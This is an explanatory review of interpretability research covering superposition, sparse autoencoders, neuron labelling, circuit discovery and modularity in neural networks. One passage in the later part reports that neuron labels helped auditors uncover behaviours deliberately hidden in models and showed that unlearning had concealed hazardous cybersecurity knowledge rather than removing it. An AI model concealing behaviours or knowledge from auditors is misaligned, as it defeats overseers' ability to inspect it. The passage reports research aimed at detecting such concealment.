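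Some of this instability probably comes from the models themselves, because changing one word also changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21 per cent of the time. A rephrased sentence is a new input, so the two sets of features are not strictly rival explanations of the same computation. Even so, an explanation of a behaviour based on features from a single sentence may apply only to that wording.

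In May 2026, *Position* responded to such problems by asking researchers to state the assumptions that would make their explanation the right one. Its slogan, "Validation is not identification", means that passing a test doesn't show that no other explanation would pass. It also asks researchers to say whether a claim is causal, explain what singles out the proposed cause, test at least one assumption and say what would change if the assumptions were false. A paper that proposed one circuit for the XOR network would have to explain what was wrong with the other 84.

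The model for this is econometrics, where authors routinely state such assumptions. The practice gives critics specific assumptions to challenge, though it hasn't ended disputes among economists. In the audit of ten interpretability papers, five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three more did so in part. A second audit found no section on assumptions in any of 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the auditors worked from titles and abstracts, which would rarely mention such a section.

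### Doing without a unique explanation

Some researchers think an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues point to a dispute about a method that changes a model's behaviour by altering its activity along a chosen direction. Makelov and colleagues warned that this can work through a dormant pathway, which would make the resulting explanation misleading. Wu and colleagues replied in part that the explanation still allowed prediction and control. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in terms of different basic quantities but predict the same results.

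Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of control. They found a piece of their language model involved in predicting emoticons and edited it by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, which is useful whether or not other decompositions of the model are equally good. But the team had chosen an easy case, and a standard fine-tuning method made the same change using 947 examples, with less effect on other text.

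Prediction and control are reasonable goals, but explanations whose predictions have matched so far may predict different results for an intervention nobody has tried. For example, someone who wants to remove an ability by deleting one part of a network needs to know whether other parts can take over. They need an explanation that researchers have tested on that kind of deletion, even if it isn't the only explanation that fits the whole network.

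Another response is to treat simplicity as one virtue among several. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with two published explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. To choose between such explanations, they list virtues from the philosophy of science. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of things an explanation assumes, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which one is right for interpretability.

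Besides simplicity, they give most weight to fruitfulness, which is success with data that researchers didn't have when they devised the explanation, and to being hard to vary. They define the latter with the function

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the known data and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases this value. This penalises explanations that people can easily patch whenever they fail. It doesn't guarantee uniqueness, however, because two very different explanations can each be better than all their close variants. The value also depends on how researchers measure complexity, so the choice of language matters here too.

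Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour a method called compact proofs, which turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should guarantee high accuracy with a proof that takes little computation to check. This gives simplicity a practical meaning, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

Fruitfulness is the most promising of these virtues for choosing between explanations that fit the existing data equally well, because such explanations can still make different predictions about a new experiment.

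## Whether each neuron or feature does one job

Even a circuit proven to be the right one would explain little unless researchers could also say what its parts do. That is hard when a single part seems to do several things. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A researcher who knew only about the cats would misinterpret the neuron's response to a photograph of a car park. Ablating it to stop the network recognising cats might also make the network worse at recognising cars.

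For years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing the features as overlapping patterns of neuron activity. If this is right, neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers have to extract the real features from combinations of neurons. Several teams now argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

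### Three features in two neurons

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, whose activity can be positive or negative, and that the network needs to keep track of three features. It can give each feature its own pattern:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Tree | −1 | 0 |

On a graph, these patterns are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. Neuron 1 responds to both cats and cars, so it looks polysemantic to anyone who examines it alone. A later layer can still tell the two apart by using both neurons. To score a feature, it multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adds the results. When only a cat is present, the scores are

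cat: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 1

car: 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ −0.5

tree: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.87 × 0 = −0.5

ReLU turns the negative scores into zeros, which leaves the right answer. The scores become wrong when features occur together. If a picture contains both a cat and a car, their patterns add up to an activity of 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, so the cat and the car each score 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the patterns cancel and every score is 0.

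How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. Let each feature be present with probability p, independently of the others. The alternative to superposition is to give two features a neuron each and ignore the third. If we measure the damage by the average squared error in the scores, it comes to

with superposition: 1.5p² + 1.5p³

ignoring one feature: p

When each feature is present half the time, superposition produces slightly more error than ignoring a feature, 0.56 against 0.5. When each is present one time in a hundred, superposition's error is 66 times smaller. Ignoring a feature causes an error every time that feature appears, whereas superposition causes one only when at least two features appear together, which becomes rare much faster than the features themselves do. Larger layers have room for many more patterns that barely overlap, so superposition could greatly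 reduce error in a real network, where most features are absent most of the time.

However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons could store two features, with cat as (0.7, 0.7) and car as (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron would respond to both, even though the layer has as many neurons as features and the patterns don't interfere. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this among three such cases. The other two are features that the network represents non-linearly and representations that it composes without having distinct features.

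### What a sparse autoencoder does

If a network does use superposition, researchers need a way to recover the patterns from the activity. Sparse autoencoders are meant to do this. An autoencoder takes the activity x at one place in the model and computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here f is a long list of feature strengths, usually much longer than x. Each column of the table D is the pattern for one feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those patterns. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following quantity small:

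‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. Some versions replace the second term with a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once. In the example with two neurons, the autoencoder could rebuild the activity for a cat from one "cat" feature, with a penalty of 1, or from one feature for each neuron, with a penalty of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. If most pictures contain only one of the three things, the dictionary with the lowest penalty is the set of three patterns that the network uses.

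This works only if features are patterns that add together, which is doubtful for features that a model arranges along curves. It also assumes that the network uses the sparsest description, which can fail in the same example. When a cat and a car appear together, their combined activity is (1, 0). Describing it as a cat plus a car gives a sparsity penalty of 2, while a single "cat with car" feature gives a penalty of 1. If the two often appear together in the training pictures, training therefore favors an autoencoder that learns the joint feature, even if the network never treats the pair as one thing.

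The method has had some success, including in the network with the cat and car neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied autoencoders to that network's early layers, where researchers had already found neurons that detect curves at some orientations but not others. The autoencoders found curve detectors for the missing orientations and split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

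The reconstructions leave something out, though. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace the activity in a language model's residual stream with the best autoencoder's version of it, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The damage had looked small because papers reported the rise in loss on an ordinary scale. When a model is already good, small improvements in loss take much more training, so an autoencoder could miss half of the model's features and still raise the loss only slightly.

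### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Researchers usually interpret an autoencoder's features by collecting the passages that activate each one most strongly and asking a language model to label what the passages have in common. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether good labels are evidence that the model being studied has learned something. They took several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They trained autoencoders on both the trained and the random versions.

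To test the labels, they gave a language model a feature's label and passages with some tokens marked, and asked whether the marked tokens activated the feature. In the largest model they tested, labels for the random versions scored about as well as labels for the trained one. In the smallest models, labels for the random versions scored noticeably lower. Labels scored close to chance when the team gave every token a fresh random representation each time it occurred, so the test wasn't simply too easy.

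Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may explain this result. Most words are rare, so text already has the sparse structure that autoencoders detect, and a random network may largely preserve it. To show that this is possible, they compressed three sparse signals into two dimensions, passed them through a small random network, and could still recover all three. A feature that fires on the word "serendipitous" can get an accurate label even if the network can't use the word.

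The scores did not capture a difference between the features of trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a greater variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. Text may also be an especially misleading case. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess games, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

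Labelling raises three separate questions: whether a neuron or feature can be labelled at all, whether the label predicts what that part does to the rest of the network, and whether the labelled parts together explain a behaviour. Finding an accurate label answers only the first. Much of the current argument about neurons comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

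### Whether people can label neurons

The strongest claims about labelling neurons come from Cammarata, who helped make the cat and car neuron famous and now works at the AI company Goodfire. In an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that most of its apparent polysemanticity comes from ordinary faults in the network's architecture and in the tools researchers used to study it.

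The cat and car neuron is his main example of a fault in the tools. Researchers used to study a neuron by having a program adjust an image's pixels until the image activated the neuron as strongly as possible. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, this procedure tended to add whiskers and fur because InceptionV1's training data contained so many animals. Cammarata's team kept the artificial images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and looked at what suppressed the neuron most. They concluded that it detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat activate it, and round things suppress it.

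This label is better than "cats and cars" because it covers cases we would not expect from the old one. It is also easy to test further, for instance with drawings of a plain V.

The other famous case was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which is useful for recognising both dogs and cars. Cammarata says this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and as far as he knows, nobody has published a second.

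Answering his question about what later neurons respond to would also help settle what the missing curve detectors mean. A curve halfway between two orientations might activate the neurons for both, and an autoencoder with a large dictionary could then give that curve its own feature. The network uses that feature only if something later in the network responds to the combination. Leiphone reports that Cammarata found autoencoder features to be several times broader than the original neurons, and that he suspects the method creates some of the features it finds.

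The rest of Cammarata's case about InceptionV1 concerns its last layer, where early researchers could interpret almost no neurons. When he retrained the network with more modern architectural features, but the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. This shows that an image classifier of that size doesn't need tangled neurons. It is weaker evidence about the original network, which has a different architecture. To study that one, he retrained the original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find as they developed. Their responses seemed to spread to related things, not to unrelated things at random.

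When a network has too few neurons, unrelated features should start to share them if the network relies on superposition. Cammarata instead expects each neuron to cover a broader but still coherent category. According to Leiphone, Cammarata tested this by cutting one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

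That result supports Cammarata's view, but curves are a fairly easy case. Most photographs contain many of them, and superposition offers little advantage when features often occur together. His comparison of whole networks across a 300-fold range of sizes is stronger evidence because it includes rarer things. In the smaller networks, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones different neurons responded to different kinds.

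Some neurons still respond to things that seem to have little in common. Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone gives the example of a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers that extends to things with a related colour, shape or setting until it also responds to broccoli.

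A long enough chain of resemblances can connect almost any two things, so a plausible chain isn't much evidence by itself. Saved copies of the network from during training would be better evidence if they showed the neuron acquiring each link in order. Cammarata says it is now easier to watch neurons grow during training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Even so, recursive generalization explains why a neuron has several jobs without reducing them to one, so anyone predicting when the "iy" neuron will fire still has to know about "do it yourself".

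For modern language models, Cammarata's numbers are for neuron poles. A neuron in these models multiplies two weighted sums, so it can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and each sign is a pole. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 per cent had two related jobs. Between 2 and 4 per cent remained unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

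These figures are far above earlier ones. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Part of the difference may come from better tools. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, in many cases that had seemed unrelated, was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure also depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one job. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the figure.

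Even if neurons mostly do one job each, superposition may still occur elsewhere in a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, which has to carry information between all the layers through relatively few dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, but the stream has only 4,096 numbers for each token. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire decomposition of a small language model's weights, which found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

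### Whether labels predict what neurons do

Cammarata's audits are mostly about what activates a neuron. His colleagues at Goodfire tested whether a neuron's label also predicts its effects. In the study that found Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could do without its weakest activations, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the neuron's strong activations into modes by these connections. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

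The team then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model used the description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly lenient, because even a vague description such as "American places" would be enough to distinguish passages about Colorado from most random text.

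In a harder test of the descriptions, the researchers ablated a neuron, used its description to predict how active it would have been on each token, and put the predicted activity back. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Both results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something about how these neurons work, and don't just list passages that happen to activate them.

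The descriptions are most reliable for the strongest activations, each of which also matters more to the model than a weaker one does. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activity is in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its range.

A neuron can also look polysemantic because researchers study only its input. Whatever activates it, an MLP neuron adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what these additions mean. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the name "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention the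 name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A neuron that seems to mix unrelated subjects may therefore have one consistent effect. But researchers can't tell from that effect when the neuron will be active, so they need to describe both its inputs and its output to predict its behaviour.

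testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a problem that affects both kinds of description, which is that a label is only as good as the range of prompts used to test it. One of the original reasons for studying a model's mechanisms was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tried. If a neuron has a rare mode that appears only in such a situation, a description based on ordinary text will probably miss it. The agents' success at writing unusually activating text is a partial answer, because they found inputs outside the sample. But they were looking for stronger examples of a job that they already knew about, and a search of that kind could easily miss a different one.

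Part of the apparent neatness may also come from how some models sort their input. In a mixture-of-experts model like the one Goodfire tested, a component called a router decides which experts process each token. An expert's neurons may seem to respond to very few kinds of token partly because the router sends them only a few kinds. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of their selectivity came from the sorting. The result may not carry over to Goodfire's model, which has not yet been checked this way and where the router's choice depends less on what the token is.

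### Whether labelled neurons add up to an explanation

Accurate labels explain a behaviour only if the labelled neurons produce it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) first found the neurons responsible for a behaviour and then asked what they do. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun, "managers", is plural.

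Their method compares each such sentence with a version in which the number of the subject has changed. For each neuron, it multiplies the difference in activity between the two versions by an estimate of how much that activity affects the choice of verb:

importance = (activity in original − activity in changed version) × estimated effect on the choice

The most important neurons form the circuit, and the researchers test it by replacing the activity of all the other neurons with averages. They also do the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest intact. If the circuit is complete, the model should then do no better than with every neuron ablated. A circuit would fail this test if it left out a group of neurons that could do the whole task on their own.

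In a model with more than 450,000 neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they measured the MLP layer's output, which mixes its neurons together. Circuits built from those mixed outputs had to be about 100 times larger. The new comparison also estimated each neuron's effect more accurately.

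Arora and colleagues point out that neurons, being part of the original model, also avoid the errors that autoencoders introduce. Their main result is about the number of neurons, though, and 200 neurons could control a verb without any of them having a clear meaning. They came closer to a full explanation with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, including the step from the city to its state, and changing those neurons' activity changed the model's answer. Here the researchers could label the neurons, predict their effects and connect them to a behaviour.

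Facts seem to be spread across more neurons than grammar is. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so the explanation was readable but long.

In inneratom-ai's test of how many neurons a model needs, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 for each token, and the largest about 286,000. If each neuron had a ten-word label, explaining how the largest model handles one token would take nearly three million words. Arora and colleagues needed far fewer neurons because they were explaining one choice between two forms of a verb, while inneratom-ai's counts cover everything that goes into predicting the next token.

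The model that Goodfire tested also looks less economical when all its active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one group of neurons untouched because it runs on every token. Including that group, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, rather than 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered this to 12 per cent. A small rise in loss can also hide the absence of many rarely used mechanisms, as Bushnaq's argument about autoencoders implies.

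Three well-known researchers responded sceptically to Cammarata's essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. This was a fair description of some of the claims about language models in October, when the evidence for them was mostly preliminary audits. Tigges and colleagues answered part of the objection with measurements in a November study, though their main results come from one model.

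Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. His figure is a judgement and not a measurement, but it is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent because the two figures describe different things. Someone could label nine-tenths of a model's neurons correctly and still be unable to explain how they work together to plan an answer or write a program.

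Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that his findings were not a full solution. He also said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter a lot, labels for every individual neuron would still leave out much of what the model does.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. His team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now tries to solve particular safety problems directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). By that standard, labelled neurons are valuable if they help solve those problems, even if they don't fully explain the model.

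In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on several open models. Neurons chosen by their labels and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing the activity of chosen neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. In models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, neurons helped show that most of the training methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

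## Whether connections form separable groups

Erasing hazardous knowledge from a model would be much easier if the neurons that carry it formed a group with few ties to the rest. A network is structurally modular if its parts form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It is functionally modular if distinct groups do distinct jobs, so that researchers can remove or change one group without disturbing the others. Researchers can measure structural modularity from the weights alone, but measuring functional modularity requires experiments on what the network does. Erasing an ability requires functional modularity, but structural modularity is easier to find, so it matters whether the structural kind is a reliable sign of the functional kind.

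### Two halves that don't divide the work

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this on small networks split into two halves in advance. Each half had 25 neurons, all connected to one another, and received an image of a different handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether exactly one of them was odd. The halves could therefore divide the work almost perfectly, since each only had to recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

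The researchers varied p, the fraction of the 625 possible connections from each half to the other that the network could use. They measured structural modularity with a standard score, Q, which compares the connections inside groups with the number expected if someone rewired the network at random. For these networks,

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

so Q is 0 when every connection exists and 0.5 when the halves have no connections between them. Researchers usually regard a network with Q above 0.4 as very modular. Here Q reaches 0.4 when p is one ninth, which still leaves about 69 connections in each direction.

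To measure specialisation, Béna and Goodman trained a separate network to read each digit from one half's activity. They also ablated each half to see which digit was then recognised less accurately, and measured how much each half's activity depended on each digit. By all three measures, the halves specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4. Specialisation rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum. The networks were tiny, but the task should have made specialisation easy, because the researchers had designed it to split neatly in two.

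When both halves of the network saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each half was too small to recognise both digits by itself. Specialisation weakened when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one then allowed a good guess at the other. It could also change within a single run, and in networks with many connections between the halves, it dropped as soon as they began to exchange signals.

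Functional modularity doesn't require structural modularity either. Suppose ten neurons in one layer each detect a different kind of wheel. Removing them might stop the network from recognising wheels and leave everything else intact, even though neurons in the same layer of a plain network aren't connected to one another. Béna and Goodman also cite work by Casper, Hod and their colleagues in which specialised functions emerged without modular structure.

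### Looking for groups in the weights

The best-known search for structural modularity in trained networks is Filan, Casper and colleagues' *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They treated each neuron as a point and the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, as the strength of a link. A standard algorithm then divided the neurons into groups, and the team scored the division by its normalised cut:

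n-cut = sum over all groups of (connection weight leaving the group ÷ group's total connection weight)

Each link inside the group counts twice toward the total, once from each end, and each link that leaves the group counts once. A low score means the groups are nearly separate.

Take two triangles of neurons in which every link has weight 1, and join them by one link of weight 0.1. Each triangle has a total of 2 × 3 + 0.1 = 6.1, so

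n-cut = 0.1/6.1 + 0.1/6.1 ≈ 0.03

If the joining link has weight 1 instead, the score is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. Dividing the score by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that crosses its boundary. This share is under 2 per cent with the weak link and 14 per cent with the strong one.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which this paper replaced, gives the clearest numbers. It studied networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons that classified small images. After training, the researchers pruned 90 per cent of each network's weights, then divided the network into four groups. Because any network with a few strong weights and many zeros will fall into rough groups by chance, they also shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and scored the shuffled networks.

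| Images | Dropout in training | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Animals and vehicles | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Animals and vehicles | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

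Untrained networks scored between 2.3 and 2.45, so the trained and pruned ones were more modular. Much of the improvement came from having fewer weights, since the shuffled networks improved almost as much. The groups were also far from separate, because a score of 2.00 with four groups means that half of a typical group's connection weight leads out of the group. The paper describes the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

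Dropout made the groups in these networks more distinct. This is surprising because dropout encourages each neuron to draw on many others, which one might expect to blur any groups.

Another experiment in the 2020 paper suggests that groups in the weights needn't correspond to jobs that a person would recognise. The researchers trained networks on images of random noise with random labels, which have no natural subtasks. Networks that couldn't learn the labels mostly ended up no more modular than their shuffles. But when the set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more modular than any of their shuffles. Their average score was 1.88, the same as for the clothing images.

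Filan and colleagues looked for a more direct link between groups and functions by placing two digits side by side in one image. In some datasets the network had to output the last digit of their sum, so processing the halves separately would help. In others both halves showed the same digit. Networks that had to add were more modular than the others relative to shuffled versions of themselves, but not in absolute terms.

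They also examined six large image classifiers trained by other researchers, and each was more modular than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions of itself. Results for medium-sized classifiers were less consistent. One design was usually no more modular than its shuffled versions unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning. All these networks classified images, so the results don't show how modular language models are.

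### Separate weights for separate jobs

Two functions may use the same neuron but different connections to it, so a search for groups of neurons can miss a separation that exists between weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore looked for modules among individual weights. They started with a function and looked for the weights it uses, instead of starting with how the network is connected.

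The researchers trained a network on a whole task and froze its weights. They then used only one part of the task to train a mask, which keeps or deletes each weight. Training penalised the mask for keeping weights, so those that remained formed a small subnetwork for that part. The researchers then inverted the mask to delete this subnetwork and test whether the rest of the task depended on it.

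The researchers tested whether networks use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when a function recurs. The networks generally separated different functions. One network learned to add and multiply, with an extra input selecting the operation. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between, because they used the same inputs and outputs. The separation was not always clean. When the researchers kept only one operation's weights and asked for the other operation, an LSTM, a type of network that works in successive steps, tended to give invalid answers, while a plain layered network tended to perform the operation whose weights remained.

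The networks mostly failed to reuse weights. The team trained them to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. The networks learned addition separately for each sum, whereas a programmer would write one routine and call it twice. Deleting an LSTM's weights for the first sum cut its accuracy on that sum from 100 to 2 per cent and left its accuracy on the second at 100 per cent. Even when the LSTM received the sums one after the other and could have used the same weights for both, deleting the weights for the first sum left accuracy at 4 per cent on that sum and 96 per cent on the second.

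Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a network has to bring different data to the same place in the same form. In a standard network, the weights that carry data also transform it. A part of the network that represents numbers in one form can't use an adder that has learned to work on numbers in another.

The networks also failed to reuse weights in a more language-like task, translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. The researchers trained the networks on every kind of command, then trained masks on a restricted set that still contained enough information to work out all the rules. The resulting subnetworks did much worse on the commands left out of that set, so the full networks must have reserved some weights for particular combinations of words, even though the same rules governed every combination. This happened in both an LSTM and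 a transformer.

In image classifiers, masks trained without one class of image removed weights that mattered almost exclusively to that class. Without the weights for aeroplanes, a network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. This is a kind of functional modularity, but the removed weights provide cues for distinguishing aeroplanes from other classes, and the network still needs shared weights to recognise aeroplanes.

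*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) applied the same kind of test to the steps within a single task. In one experiment, a network saw four images, each containing two shapes. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick out the fourth. It could do this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by comparing each image with a stored template that combined them. If it checked them separately, there should be a subnetwork that handles "inside" but not "touching", and deleting it should damage the network's judgement of "inside" more than its judgement of "touching".

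Lepori and colleagues generally found this pattern in image classifiers and in BERT-Small, a four-layer language model that they tested on grammatical agreement. Some results were mixed. In networks trained on a rule about number and contact, a small subnetwork seemed to handle contact, while the judgement of number was more spread out.

Choosing which weights to keep is a form of learning, so a mask might create a specialised subnetwork that the original network never used. To check this, the team applied the procedure to networks with random weights. Three of the main results did not differ significantly from the results for random networks, but the others did. In the language model, the separation was more reliable after pretraining (earlier training on general text). Pretraining did not make it more reliable in the image classifiers.

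The two studies are compatible, because a network can keep the steps of one task apart and still learn the same step again elsewhere. In both, however, the researchers had to choose a function to look for before training a mask, so the method can confirm a proposed division but can't list the divisions the network uses.

### Whether experts specialise

Many recent language models have separate groups built in. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts in a layer have no direct connections to one another. Engineers adopt the design mainly because it saves computing power, but it is natural to hope that one expert will handle biology and another law.

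The evidence doesn't support the idea that each expert in a mixture-of-experts model handles its own subject area. Early studies of multilingual models found experts that mostly served particular languages. But according to *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), later work found that routing follows human subject areas only loosely and that single experts often respond to several unrelated things. Context can also change what an expert does. The paper itself claims that models rely on the same "standing committee" of experts across domains.

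In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used a language model to interpret hundreds of experts, and concluded that experts specialise more narrowly, in small tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They also found that neurons inside experts were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary MLP layers, especially in models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token.

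These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an expert could specialise in a task and still look like a generalist to someone who sorts text by subject. An expert that closes brackets, for example, is useful in physics, economics and computer science. But even if we can clearly describe what an expert does, removing it might disturb the rest of the network. All the experts read from and write to the same residual stream, so others may depend on what it writes there.

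### Training networks to be modular

If ordinary training doesn't reliably produce separate groups, researchers can change the training. Filan and colleagues trained small digit-classifying networks with a penalty for a high normalised cut. In pruned networks, with twelve groups, the average normalised cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, and accuracy on new images fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent. Without pruning, accuracy didn't fall, but the gain in modularity was doubtful. The normalised cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffled versions of the same networks averaged 8.14, so the trained weights were arranged less modularly than random ones.

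*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) is more critical of training for clusterability, reporting that forcing weights into groups reduces accuracy and doesn't give the groups meaningful roles. This fits what Béna and Goodman found in their divided networks. The paper instead makes groups of neurons compete for inputs. Accuracy stayed close to normal, and the groups' activity came to correlate with particular classes of input.

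In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) give neurons positions in space and penalise long connections, inspired by the brain, where such connections take more resources. This method produced visibly modular networks on many simple tasks, including formulas and small classification problems. They conjecture that ordinary networks lack modules because of a symmetry, in which swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties. The symmetry explains why related neurons don't end up side by side, but not why they fail to form groups, since the swap also leaves the normalised cut unchanged. The modules may come more from the penalty on long connections than from breaking the symmetry.

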